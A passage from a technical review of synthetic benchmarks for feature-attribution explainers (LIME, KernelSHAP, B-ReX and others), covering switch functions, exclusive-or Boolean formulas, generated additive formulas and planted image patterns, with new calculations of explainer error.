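One would expect explanations to improve away from the switch, where an input's neighbours should all follow the same formula. LIME's did not. In the 2019 paper, Yoon and colleagues left LIME out of their plot of error against distance because its error was above 1.6 at every distance, for all three functions. (The later average of 1.56 for 2,000 examples doesn't quite fit this description, but the difference is small.)

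LIME's default sampling explains most of this. With eleven unbinned features, the weighted samples are centred only 14% of the way from the data mean to the explained input, and their spread is 0.93 standard deviations. Even when the input's X₁₀ is two standard deviations from the switch, 38% of the weighted samples fall on the other side of it. The table compares the resulting error on Syn1 with the error from sampling a Gaussian centred on the input, as in C-LIME. These are new calculations, for an input where the two formulas give the same output.

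| Distance of X₁₀ from the switch | LIME's default sampling, no bins | Centred cloud of width 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.00 |

With the default sampling, the calculated error falls slowly. The reported error doesn't fall even that much, so something else must have contributed, perhaps sampling noise. Binning could also have contributed, because binned coefficients are not slopes.

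Samples centred on the input do much better because nearly all of them fall on the correct side of the switch once the input is two widths away from it. With a width of 0.1, an appreciable share of samples would fall on the wrong side only for the 24% of inputs with X₁₀ within 0.3 of the switch. Comparing LIMIS with this kind of sampling would show how much of its advantage comes from learning which examples to use and how much from LIME's poor default neighbourhood.

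Near the switch, narrowing the cloud can make the error worse. If the two formulas give different outputs at the explained input, the function jumps at the boundary, and the surrogate represents the jump as a slope in X₁₀. For an input exactly on the boundary and a jump of 3, the coefficient of X₁₀ is 2.4 with a width of 0.5 and 12 with a width of 0.1. The coefficient grows without limit as the cloud narrows, so it depends on the width as much as on the model.

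Yoon and colleagues' measure counts all of this coefficient as error, because X₁₀ appears in neither formula. Yet it may be the most useful part of the explanation for the user, since a tiny change in X₁₀ would change the output by 3. Lee and colleagues' switching test likewise gives c a weight of 0. In both tests, an explainer scores better for finding the formula that applies to the input and worse for mentioning the feature that selects the formula.

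An explanation that is perfect by this standard therefore contains no sign of the switch. At X₁₀ = 2, the centred cloud of width 0.5 gives the correct coefficients with an R² of almost exactly 1, but the user has no warning that different coefficients apply when X₁₀ is negative. LIMIS has the same limitation. It stores what it learns about the switch only in the network that selects the examples, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this network is a black box.

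## Boolean formulas with and without exclusive-or

A Boolean formula combines true-or-false inputs using operations such as AND, OR, NOT and exclusive-or. Its truth table lists the output for every combination of inputs and is finite, so researchers can train a network until it gets every row right. They can also compare formulas with and without exclusive-or to test whether that operation in particular makes an explainer fail.

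### Networks trained on the whole truth table

Tritscher, Ring and colleagues (2020) built such a test in *Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data*. They wanted to explain fraud detection in business records, where many features are categories rather than numbers. According to the University of Würzburg Data Science Chair's *XAI Evaluation Datasets*, each of their data sets has 12 Boolean columns and one row for each of the 4,096 possible combinations. Only the first few columns determine the label. In the exclusive-or set, for example, the label is the first column XOR the second, and the other ten don't affect it. An extra column lists each row's relevant features.

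An input is relevant if it decides the result of the operation it feeds into. In True AND False, only the False is relevant, because the result can't change unless the False does. Tritscher and colleagues trained a network to 100% accuracy on each formula, ran the explainers on that network, and counted how often an explanation's top features were exactly the relevant ones.

The perfect accuracy guards against the blame problem, where a bad explanation could be the fault of either the network or the explainer. *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* (Tritscher, Krause and Hotho, 2023) uses well-performing models for the same reason. For explainers that only switch inputs between True and False, a perfect truth table rules out network error, because the network equals the formula on every input they can produce. But many explainers "remove" a feature by setting it to a neutral value,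 such as one halfway between True and False, and a network that is right on all 4,096 rows can still give any output at that value.

*Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the University of Würzburg Data Science Chair's summary of its own work, reports that many of the eight methods tested failed even on a basic exclusive-or. Most methods did better on formulas without exclusive-or, but scores on these formulas also fell quickly and consistently as the formulas grew. The summary doesn't list scores by method, so it gives no result for LIME.

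### Causal responsibility as the right answer

Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) repeated and extended the experiment in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, testing KernelSHAP and several other explainers, but not LIME. They object to the yes-or-no definition of relevance because they argue that both inputs matter in True OR True, even though changing either one alone leaves the result True. They instead use causal responsibility, which gives each of these inputs 1/2 because one other input has to change before changing it affects the result.

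If each variable appears only once in a formula, responsibility takes two passes to compute. The first works upwards from the inputs and records, for every operation, the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to alter its result. The second works down from the output and counts, for each input, how many others have to change first. Take x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) with all three inputs true:

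1. Altering the OR takes two changes, since both x₂ and x₃ must become false. Altering the whole formula takes one, since x₁ alone can do it.
2. Nothing else has to change before x₁ matters, so its responsibility is 1.
3. x₂ matters only once x₃ has become false, and the reverse, so each has a responsibility of 1/2.

For formulas that repeat a variable, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues go through the whole truth table by brute force.

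They generated ten random formulas for each size from 3 to 10 variables, in two families, one using only AND and OR and the other also allowing NOT and exclusive-or. Every network has 12 inputs, regardless of formula size, and six layers of 20 units. They scored explanations by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of shares that each add to 1. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 0.69 if they don't overlap, using natural logarithms.

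| Explainer | AND/OR, 3 variables | AND/OR, 10 variables | With NOT and XOR, 3 variables | With NOT and XOR, 10 variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-ReX | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.303 |

B-ReX is the researchers' own tool. It masks blocks of inputs, estimates each block's responsibility from how the output changes, and then splits the blocks that matter into smaller ones. The benchmark uses responsibility as the right answer, so B-ReX estimates the quantity it is scored on, while the other tools estimate something else. In the example above, the exact Shapley shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the responsibilities, scaled to add up to 1, are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The divergence between them is only 0.014, so at least on this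 formula, the difference in definition explains little of the 0.094 that sampled Shapley values score.

With ten variables, allowing NOT and exclusive-or raises KernelSHAP's divergence by 0.097 and that of sampled Shapley values by 0.094. Of the two methods, only KernelSHAP fits a linear model, so its divergence should have risen noticeably more if the linear fit were the reason exclusive-or is difficult.

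### Whether exclusive-or causes KernelSHAP's failure

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also reproduced the Würzburg test, with its original definition of relevance. The table gives the share of explanations whose top features were exactly the relevant ones. The last column gives a newly calculated score for a random ranking of the 12 inputs. This calculation assumes that the AND and OR have two inputs, like the Würzburg exclusive-or, and counts both inputs as relevant when neither alone determines the output.

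| Formula | B-ReX | Sampled Shapley values | KernelSHAP | Random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 0.992 | 0.880 | 0.068 | 0.049 |
| OR | 0.986 | 0.878 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| XOR | 1.000 | 0.692 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| (x₁ XOR x₂) AND (x₃ XOR x₄) | 0.638 | 0.536 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

It is tempting to read KernelSHAP's column from top to bottom and conclude that exclusive-or defeats it. But KernelSHAP has already failed on AND. Its scores then fall because the test gets stricter: half the rows of an AND have a single relevant input, which a random ranking puts first one time in 12, while an exclusive-or always has two, which a random ranking puts on top one time in 66. (All the exact-match scores in the paper are multiples of 0.002, which suggests that they come from 500 rows per formula. The standard error of the 0.024 would then be about 0.007.)

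The same pattern appears in longer formulas. On (((x₁ XOR x₂) AND x₃) XOR …), KernelSHAP scored 0.030 with three variables, 0.002 with four, 0.038 with five and 0.002 with six. A random ranking would score about 0.027 with three and 0.006 with four. The scores alternate between higher and lower values because a final AND often leaves only one relevant input, while a final exclusive-or always adds another.

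KernelSHAP's linear form can't explain why its rankings were no better than chance. With enough samples, its coefficients are the Shapley values, and sampled Shapley values scored 0.880 on AND. The remaining possible causes are the baseline, the number of perturbed inputs and the scoring.

The wrong baseline could make an explanation of exclusive-or wrong. With False as the baseline, both Shapley values are zero when both inputs are true, as the first worked example of exclusive-or showed. But even with that baseline, KernelSHAP should find both inputs of an AND whenever both are true. This happens in a quarter of the rows, so its score should be at least 0.25, not 0.068.

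Using too few perturbed inputs is a more likely explanation, and it would fit with Lee and colleagues' benchmark, where KernelSHAP also did badly on plain AND and OR rules. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues ran the explainers in Captum at its default settings and don't state how many perturbed inputs they used. They could have avoided the question by computing every Shapley value exactly, since 12 features give only 4,096 combinations of kept and replaced features.

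But a small sample doesn't easily explain both sets of results. A divergence of 0.127 on the three-variable AND/OR formulas means that, on average, at least 68% of KernelSHAP's weight fell on inputs with some responsibility. A random ranking would put at most 25% there, since only three of the 12 inputs can matter. On another three-variable AND/OR formula, however, KernelSHAP's exact-match score was 0.050, against 0.704 for sampled Shapley values. An explainer that puts two-thirds of its weight on responsible inputs should have a much higher exact-match score than 0.050. Either the settings differed between the two experiments or the scoring code misread KernelSHAP's output. Until someone reruns the test, the exact-match scores are poor evidence about KernelSHAP or exclusive-or.

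The scores for sampled Shapley values are more believable, and they fall from 0.880 on AND to 0.692 on exclusive-or. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues explain the drop by pointing out that a True input to an exclusive-or can raise or lower the output, depending on the other input, which makes the estimates very sensitive to how the method samples.

That depends on the baseline too. The formulas allow a third value, Unassigned, and follow Kleene's three-valued logic, in which the output stays Unassigned while it could still be either True or False. If the baseline is Unassigned and the network follows this logic, an exclusive-or has no definite output until both inputs are assigned. The input assigned second gets all the credit, so each input gets half when averaged over both orders. In True AND False, the False input determines the output by itself, so it gets all the credit. The same reasoning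 works for OR and for the AND of two exclusive-ors, so exact Shapley values would always identify the relevant inputs in all four formulas.

Sampling the orders wouldn't do much harm either, because an input that the network ignores gets exactly zero in every order. The network is the more likely cause. If it was trained only on True and False, its training didn't determine its output at Unassigned, so it may respond there to inputs that the formula never uses, even if it reproduces the truth table perfectly.

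### What LIME would do with the same formulas

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues left LIME out, but we can calculate what it would return on the Würzburg data. If LIME treats each column as a category, it draws True and False equally often, because they are equally common in the truth table. It then records whether each bit matches the explained input. Every perturbed input is a row of the truth table, so a network with perfect accuracy gives the same outputs as the formula.

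With 12 columns, LIME's default bandwidth is 2.6, and each flipped bit multiplies a perturbed input's weight by 0.93. The table gives the resulting coefficients, with outputs coded as +1 for True and −1 for False, and their standard errors for 5,000 perturbed inputs.

| Formula and explained input | Coefficients | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True AND True | 1.04 and 1.04 | 0.014 |
| True AND False | 0.96 and −1.04 | 0.014 |
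| XOR, any input | 0.07 in size for both | 0.028 |
| AND of two XORs, any input | 0.04 in size for all four | 0.025 |

Exclusive-or is harder for LIME than AND. On AND, the coefficients are far larger than the noise. On exclusive-or, they are only 2.6 standard errors from zero, and both relevant inputs would rank above all ten irrelevant columns in a little under 60% of runs. With about 19,000 perturbed inputs, the coefficients would be five standard errors from zero. On the AND of two exclusive-ors, the signal is even weaker, and LIME gives all four inputs almost the same weight at every row, including rows where only one of the exclusive-ors decides the output.

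An exact-match score would overstate LIME's accuracy on AND. At True AND False, only the second input is relevant, and LIME ranks it first, so the explanation counts as correct. But LIME gives the first input a coefficient of 0.96, nearly as large as the second's, even though changing the first input alone doesn't change the output. The coefficient is that large because the second input is flipped to True in almost half of the weighted perturbed inputs, and in those the first input does affect the output.

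### Parity at different kernel widths

LIME's default kernel is so wide that exclusive-or almost disappears from the explanation. A narrower kernel restores the relevant bits to it and raises the fidelity score, but also makes one kind of error worse. The calculation below is new to this report and covers exclusive-or and its extension, the parity of k bits.

Suppose the black box outputs +1 at the explained input and every flipped bit reverses the sign. In the perturbed inputs, each bit is flipped with probability 1/2, and the kernel multiplies an input's weight by w for every flipped bit.

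1. Record each bit as +1 if it is unchanged and −1 if it has flipped. The output is the product of these k numbers.
2. In the weighted sample, a bit is unchanged with probability 1/(1 + w) and flipped with probability w/(1 + w). Its average is therefore m = (1 − w)/(1 + w).
3. If bit j is unchanged, the output averages mᵏ⁻¹, the product of the other bits' averages. If bit j has flipped, it averages −mᵏ⁻¹. The coefficient is the difference, 2mᵏ⁻¹.
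4. Each column of zeros and ones has variance w/(1 + w)², which equals (1 − m²)/4. The k columns together account for a variance of k · m²ᵏ⁻²(1 − m²).
5. The square of the output is always 1 and its mean is mᵏ, so its variance is 1 − m²ᵏ.

Dividing the fourth quantity by the fifth gives

R² = k · m²ᵏ⁻²(1 − m²) / (1 − m²ᵏ)

Flipping one bit changes the output by 2, so a surrogate that describes single flips correctly has coefficients of 2.

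| w | Bandwidth | Two bits: coefficient, R² | Three bits: coefficient, R² | Five bits: coefficient, R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.72 | 1.23 | 0.33, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.002 | 0.001, 0.000 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 1.08, 0.45 | 0.58, 0.18 | 0.17, 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.41 | 1.81, 0.90 | 1.64, 0.81 | 1.34, 0.64 |

As w approaches zero, every coefficient approaches 2 and R² approaches 1, for any number of bits. With quartile bins, R² could not exceed two-thirds because a feature could leave its bin without changing the output. Here, flipping any bit changes the output, so that limit does not apply.

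The narrow surrogate for two bits looks excellent. It names the right bits, its coefficients are within 10% of the correct value, and its R² is 0.90. Here is what it predicts at w = 0.05:

| Bits flipped | Black box | Surrogate | Share of the total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.99 | 90.7% |
| One | −1 | −0.82 | 9.1% |
| Both | 1 | −2.63 | 0.2% |

Flipping both bits leaves the output of an exclusive-or unchanged, but the surrogate predicts a fall of 3.62, to a value the black box cannot produce. This error barely affects R² because perturbed inputs with both bits flipped carry only 0.2% of the weight.

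For two bits, the surrogate predicts a fall of 4m when both flip, and R² simplifies to 2m²/(1 + m²), so the predicted fall and R² both increase with m. At w = 0.72, where R² is 0.05, the surrogate's error on the joint change is only 0.65. An analyst who narrows the kernel until R² is high therefore gets better predictions for single changes but much worse ones for joint changes.

The Boolean benchmarks can't detect this error. When both inputs are true, AND and exclusive-or have the same relevant inputs and the same responsibilities, 1 for each. A narrow surrogate also fits them almost alike, with coefficients of 1.90 and an R² of 0.98 for AND at w = 0.05, against 1.81 and 0.90 for exclusive-or. But flipping both inputs lowers the output of AND by 2 and leaves that of exclusive-or unchanged. An explanation of exclusive-or could therefore get a perfect score under both definitions and still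 mislead readers about what happens when both inputs change together.

With 12 columns, LIME's sampler produces too few nearby inputs for this narrow setting. Of 5,000 perturbed inputs, only one or two would match the explained input on every bit, and about 15 would differ from it by one bit. The total weight at w = 0.05 would be about 2, so LIME's default penalty would shrink the coefficients to about a tenth of their proper size. An analyst would have to generate the nearby inputs deliberately.

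Someone who does that can also check joint changes directly. There are 66 ways to flip two of 12 bits, and one query to the black box for each shows whether the output changes by the sum of the two single changes. For the exclusive-or, the relevant pair would fail this check because the single changes sum to −4 but the actual change is 0. Parity over three or more bits fails the same check on every pair of its bits.

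## Large sets of generated formulas with interactions

Most of the tests so far used one or a few formulas, so their results may depend on the formulas chosen. With thousands of generated formulas, a researcher can plot an explainer's error against the number of features or the number that interact. Carmichael and Scheirer did this with 2,000 formulas in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021). They described the same experiment in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), this time including the generator's settings.

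### How the generator builds a formula

Each formula is a sum of terms, which the generator adds in three steps:

1. It chooses the features that the formula will use. The rest stay in the data as unused columns.
2. It adds one term for every used feature and applies nonlinear operations to some of them. Squares, cubes, square roots, exponentials and logarithms are among the most common.
3. It adds interaction terms, which join two or three features, mostly by multiplication or division.

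An example that appears in both papers is x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, with x₂ and x₃ unused. The settings come from the 2023 paper:

| Setting | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Number of features | ten values from 2 to 1,024 |
| Unused features | 0% to 95% of all features |
| Nonlinear operations | 0% to 150% of the used features |
| Interaction terms | 0%, 17%, 33% or 50% of the used features |
| Features per interaction | 2 or 3 |

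Carmichael and Scheirer drew each feature independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. They used the formula itself as the black box, so imperfect training could not affect the results.

### Matching terms to features

The true contribution of a term is its value at the explained input. This value is easy to compare with an explanation if the term has one feature. It is harder if the term is a product of two or three features, because the product has a single value but LIME and KernelSHAP assign a separate number to each feature.

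The matching algorithm, MatchEffects, links each term of the model to the features in the explanation that the term contains. It then groups connected terms and features, and compares the total contribution of the features in each group with the total value of the terms. For x₁x₂ + x₃, it compares the combined contribution of x₁ and x₂ with the value of x₁x₂, and the contribution of x₃ with the value of x₃. In the example with the logarithm, both features that the model uses end up in the same group, so the test checks only whether their contributions add up to the output.

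Carmichael and Scheirer also convert the explanations so that they can be compared with the true contributions. They put LIME's coefficients back into the features' original units and multiply each by the feature's value. KernelSHAP's contributions are relative to an average output, so the researchers add back the average true value of the terms in each group. They then list the group totals and measure the cosine and Euclidean distances between this list and the true one. The cosine distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The Euclidean distance also takes size into account.

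An explanation that attributes the whole product of x₁ and x₂ to x₁ and nothing to x₂ passes this test. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore also report how closely the terms and features overlap. This score is 1 if every term has a single feature and 0.5 if every term has a separate pair of features.

If the generator picks the features for each interaction at random, about three-quarters of the used features in a large formula end up in one group at the highest settings (three features per interaction, and half as many interactions as used features). The test compares only a single total for those features, so it is weakest on the formulas with the most interactions.

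### Error against dimension and interactions

Carmichael and Scheirer compared LIME with KernelSHAP, MAPLE and partial dependence, which averages the output over the data while holding one feature at a chosen value. Both papers report that every explainer's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features per interaction. KernelSHAP had the smallest error. Whether LIME or MAPLE ranked higher depended on whether error was measured by cosine or Euclidean distance.

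LIME was the exception in one plot, where its error seemed to fall as the number of features rose. Carmichael and Scheirer attribute this to LIME having explained only the simpler of the large formulas. According to both papers, LIME explained 39% of the 2,000 formulas, compared with 91% for KernelSHAP, 82% for partial dependence and 80% for MAPLE.

LIME's failures came mostly from formulas that are undefined for some inputs. Suppose a formula contains log(x) and the data for x run from 0 to 1. Without bins, LIME draws x from a Gaussian with the same mean and spread, so about 4% of the draws are negative and have no logarithm. Carmichael and Scheirer reasonably count such failures as a limitation of the explainer, but the averages for different explainers therefore cover different formulas.

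The number of features is also confounded with the number of interactions, because the generator sets interactions as a share of the features used. A formula with 4 features has at most 2 interaction terms, while one with 1,024 has up to 512.

### What the rising error measures

According to the 2023 paper, LIME ran without bins, on 5,000 samples and otherwise mostly at its defaults. From these settings, we can calculate what LIME should return for a product, apart from sampling noise. Its default sampling pulls towards the data mean, more strongly as the number of columns rises. The table gives the contribution LIME would report for a product as a share of the product's true value.

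| Number of features | Product of two | Product of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 62% | 28% |
| 16 | 20% | 3% |
| 64 | 5% | 0.2% |

LIME's error on products therefore rises with both dimension and interaction order, as Carmichael and Scheirer found. But LIME shrinks x², which involves no interaction, by exactly the same amount as a product of two features. The rise with dimension comes largely from LIME's default neighbourhood and would also occur in curved formulas without interactions.

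Centring the samples on the explained input would not produce a good score either. For x₁x₂, the exact slopes with respect to x₁ and x₂ are x₂ and x₁. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives x₁x₂ twice, so the total is double the true value. For a product of three features, the total is triple the true value. Even an explainer that returned exact gradients would therefore score worse as the interaction order rose.

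Exact Shapley values would have no error on any of these formulas. Because groups share no features, the Shapley values in each group add up to the group's true value minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back. KernelSHAP's rising error must therefore come from estimating the Shapley values or from the conversion. Interactions add noise to the estimate, as in Lee and colleagues' cancellation test, and adding features increases the number of combinations to sample.

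The 2023 paper reports a puzzling result for the formula with the logarithm. KernelSHAP's average cosine distance is 0.492, and the gap widens as one feature approaches zero. KernelSHAP forces its contributions to add up to the output minus the baseline output, and the test checks only the total for this formula, so the interaction can't have caused the gap. A wrong constant might have, but it would shift every input by the same amount, so part of the cause is probably elsewhere in the software.

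Carmichael and Scheirer attribute the explainers' failures to two assumptions, that features are independent and that the model is locally linear. The independence assumption can't have contributed to the failures on the generated formulas, because their features are independent.

### Additive models trained on real data

The same matching works for trained models with a known additive structure. Carmichael and Scheirer trained generalised additive models, which fit a smooth curve or surface for each term, and neural networks made of one small network per term. Both papers print the same average cosine distances:

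| Data and model | LIME | KernelSHAP | MAPLE | Partial dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boston house prices, additive model | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston house prices, network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS, additive model | 0.781 | 0.000 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.062 | 0.001 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| Home-equity credit, additive model | 0.949 | 0.003 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
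| Home-equity credit, network | 0.193 | 0.001 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits, network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

Interactions can't explain most of LIME's error here. On the Boston data, the overlap score in the 2023 paper is 0.979, so nearly every term contains only one feature. On each of the first three data sets, the additive model and the network had the same terms, yet LIME's error was 4 to 13 times larger on the additive model.

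Constants may account for some of the difference. When x is 0, the term exp(x) contributes 1, but LIME's converted contribution is its slope times 0, or 0. LIME puts the missing 1 in its intercept, which the test ignores, while KernelSHAP gets the constant back from the true terms. Carmichael and Scheirer note that some explanations follow the shape of the true curve but sit too high or too low.

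LIME also made errors that a constant doesn't explain. One Boston feature is derived from the share of Black residents in a town. Carmichael and Scheirer found that LIME's explanations of the network recovered this feature's average contribution but missed how it varied. KernelSHAP recovered the curve well, with an error of 0.129 compared with LIME's 3.04.

### Guidotti's synthetic classifiers

Riccardo Guidotti published another generator in 2021, which produces synthetic classifiers with known logic. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, the correct explanation for tabular data in this generator is the gradient with respect to each feature.

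*Explanations Go Linear* (Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) used this generator to test a new explainer, ILLUME. ILLUME trains one neural network to produce a separate linear transformation for each input, then fits one simple surrogate to the transformed data. For each number of features, Piaggesi and colleagues generated five classifiers and explained 2,048 inputs per classifier. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the explanations and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

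| Features used + unused | LIME | KernelSHAP | One logistic regression for all inputs | Best ILLUME version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 + 0 | 0.420 | 0.303 | 0.275 | 0.603 |
| 8 + 0 | 0.267 | 0.350 | 0.217 | 0.479 |
| 16 + 0 | 0.102 | 0.030 | 0.107 | 0.181 |
| 16 + 16 | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.092 | 0.133 |
| 16 + 48 | 0.054 | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.085 |

LIME's similarity falls by three-quarters between 4 and 16 used features, and by about half again when 48 unused features join them. From 16 features on, LIME does slightly worse than a single logistic regression, which isn't local at all. (Piaggesi and colleagues multiply the regression's coefficients by the feature values, which probably lowers its score against a gradient.)

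These averages don't show which kind of structure makes LIME fail. The classifiers that Piaggesi and colleagues call linear must contain curves, interactions or both, because the logistic regression reproduced only 78% of their decisions with four features. It would have reproduced nearly all of them if the boundaries had been straight. Carmichael and Scheirer's plots average over products, ratios, logarithms and other operations, so they can show that error rises with the number of interacting features, but not which operations LIME gets wrong. Finding that out would require separate averages for each operation.

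### One explanation under different right answers

KernelSHAP has a far smaller error than LIME when the right answer is the value of the terms, but LIME does better in four of the five rows above, where the right answer is a gradient. The classifiers and formulas differ, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the choice of right answer caused the reversal, but a comparison on a single formula can.

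Jerome Friedman's 1991 test function, which scikit-learn supplies for testing regression methods, has one interaction, one curve and two straight lines:

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

The features are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The next two tables show new calculations for an input with all five features at 0.9, using LIME with its bins turned off and its default sampling.

| Features | Gradient | Value of the term | Shapley values | LIME's slopes |
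| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ and x₂ | −23.4 each | 5.6 together | 0.2 each | 4.0 each |
| x₃ | 16.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| x₄ | 10.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| x₅ | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Scoring each explanation by cosine similarity, with Carmichael and Scheirer's conversions for the comparison with the terms, gives:

| Explanation | Similarity to the gradient | Similarity to the values of the terms |
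| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact gradient | 1.00 | −0.16 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.01 | 0.99 |

LIME's explanation scores an almost perfect 0.99 by one standard but is unrelated to the right answer by the other. Using a neighbourhood around the data mean, LIME gives x₁ and x₂ positive slopes, although raising either one slightly from 0.9 lowers the output. The 0.99 is partly luck, because these wrong slopes, multiplied by the feature values, add up to about the right total for the pair.

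Carmichael and Scheirer use a case of this kind to argue against Guidotti's use of gradients. If a feature's gradient is negative but its contribution is positive, a correct explanation in terms of contributions will look wrong when compared with the gradient. They add that gradient-based attributions can be noisy. The argument about signs is sound for KernelSHAP, which reports contributions, but weaker for unbinned LIME, whose coefficients are slopes.

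Their own method can be criticised for the reverse reason, that matching terms favours KernelSHAP. They defend it as the fairest comparison available because it converts every explainer's output into contributions. They criticise earlier tests for comparing explanations directly with the coefficients of a linear model. They also let each explainer use as many features as it could and rounded negligible contributions to zero, which tends to help the explainers. These precautions deal with units and noise but not with LIME's intercept or the doubling of products. The 2021 paper says that the method can identify poor explainers but can't prove that an explainer is faithful for all models. The Friedman example suggests that the method is also limited in identifying poor explainers, since it would make even an exact gradient look poor.

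### Small steps as the right answer

Guidotti also co-authored the 2026 framework by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who lower one feature slightly and record the trained model's response. They criticise his earlier generator because its rule-based classifiers can test only explainers that use a trained model's inputs and outputs but not its internals.

Their tabular experiment has three features between 0 and 1. The label is positive if

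0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

The threshold creates an interaction even without a product in the formula, because x₃ can change the label only when the other two variables bring the sum close enough to 0.6. The black box was a neural network with precision and recall of 0.98. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared each explanation's shares of importance with the correct shares using an overlap score, which is 1 for a perfect match, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.

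| Explainer | Overlap | Divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.980 | 0.092 |
| LORE, which fits a small decision tree near the input | 0.784 | 1.204 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 1.983 |
| DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with a baseline | 0.636 | 2.011 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 2.315 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 3.806 |

LIME comes last on both measures. But the reference answer is based on a small step, which makes it close to a gradient, so the gradient's near-perfect score is expected. LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all used a baseline of 0, so they measured something other than the effect of a small step.

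The difference can be large even without the threshold. For the weighted sum at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = x₃ = 0.5, a small step gives x₁ only 1% of the importance, because the sine is flat at x₁ = 1. Setting the features to 0 one at a time gives x₁ 65%, and the sum can never reach 0.6 without x₁. An explanation that exactly reported the effects of setting each feature to 0 would have an overlap of 0.36 with the small-step answer.

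Setting a feature to 0 would also have kept the altered input within the range of the training data, since 0 is one of the 101 values each feature takes.

LIME's rank also depended on the type of data and the measure. On silhouettes of synthetic birds, it had the lowest overlap of six explainers (0.293) but best separated important pixels from randomly chosen ones (AUC 0.932). On time series made from the birds' outlines, it came second of five on every measure, behind RISE, which hides random parts of the input and records how the output changes.

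## Exclusive-or planted in images

An image gives a linear surrogate thousands of features instead of ten, and neighbouring pixels often have similar values. In *XAI-TRIS* (2023), Clark, Wilming and Haufe planted an exclusive-or in images to test whether explanations find the pixels that carry information about the class. A pixel unrelated to the class can still help a network predict it, and the explanations' scores depend heavily on this effect. Most of the tests on tabular data avoided this complication.

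### Building the images

The images are 64 × 64 pixels. Each one contains a T, an L, or both on a noisy background, and each letter is made of four square blocks. In three of the four scenarios, the shapes and backgrounds are scaled to be equally strong overall, then combined as α × shape + (1 − α) × background. In the multiplicative scenario, the shape weakens the background instead. The last two columns give α and the test accuracy of one of the networks, a multi-layer perceptron.

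| Scenario | What determines the class | White background | Correlated background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | T at top left, or L at bottom right | 0.03, 87.9% | 0.02, 100% |
| Multiplicative | the same, but the shape weakens the background | 0.64, 85.8% | 0.04, 89.2% |
| Moving shapes | T or L, in any position and rotation | 0.575, 88.9% | 0.375, 99.5% |
| Exclusive-or | whether T and L have the same sign | 0.1, 99.9% | 0.1, 100% |

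In the exclusive-or images, both shapes are always present in the same places, and each is either brighter or darker than its surroundings. The class is 0 if both are brighter or both are darker, and 1 if they differ.

The white background has independent noise at every pixel. Clark and colleagues made the correlated background by blurring this noise with a Gaussian filter 10 pixels wide. For the third background, they used photographs from ImageNet. They generated 40,000 images for each combination and trained a four-layer perceptron and a convolutional network on 90% of them. They also trained a logistic regression on the linear scenario.

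The true pixels are those that the shapes cover. In the linear scenario the positions of both shapes count, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. The linear and exclusive-or scenarios therefore have the same true pixels, about 512 of the 4,096. The researchers compared the absolute values of each explanation with this set in three ways:

- Precision: if there are k true pixels, the share of the explanation's top k pixels that are among them.
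- Earth mover's score: 1 minus the cost of moving the explanation's weight onto the true pixels, as a fraction of the longest distance in the image.
- Importance mass accuracy: the share of the explanation's total weight that lies on true pixels. The remainder is false-positive weight.

The comparison includes four baselines that do not use the network: random numbers, the image itself, and the Sobel and Laplace edge detectors. Random numbers should score about 12.5% on both precision and mass accuracy, since one pixel in eight is a true pixel.

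### LIME on the linear and exclusive-or images

LIME was one of 16 explainers in the test. Clark and colleagues plot the scores but don't list them. They report that LIME performed poorly in every scenario and produced no meaningful average maps, though it did better on a smaller version of the benchmark with 8 × 8 images. They also ran KernelSHAP but don't comment on it separately.

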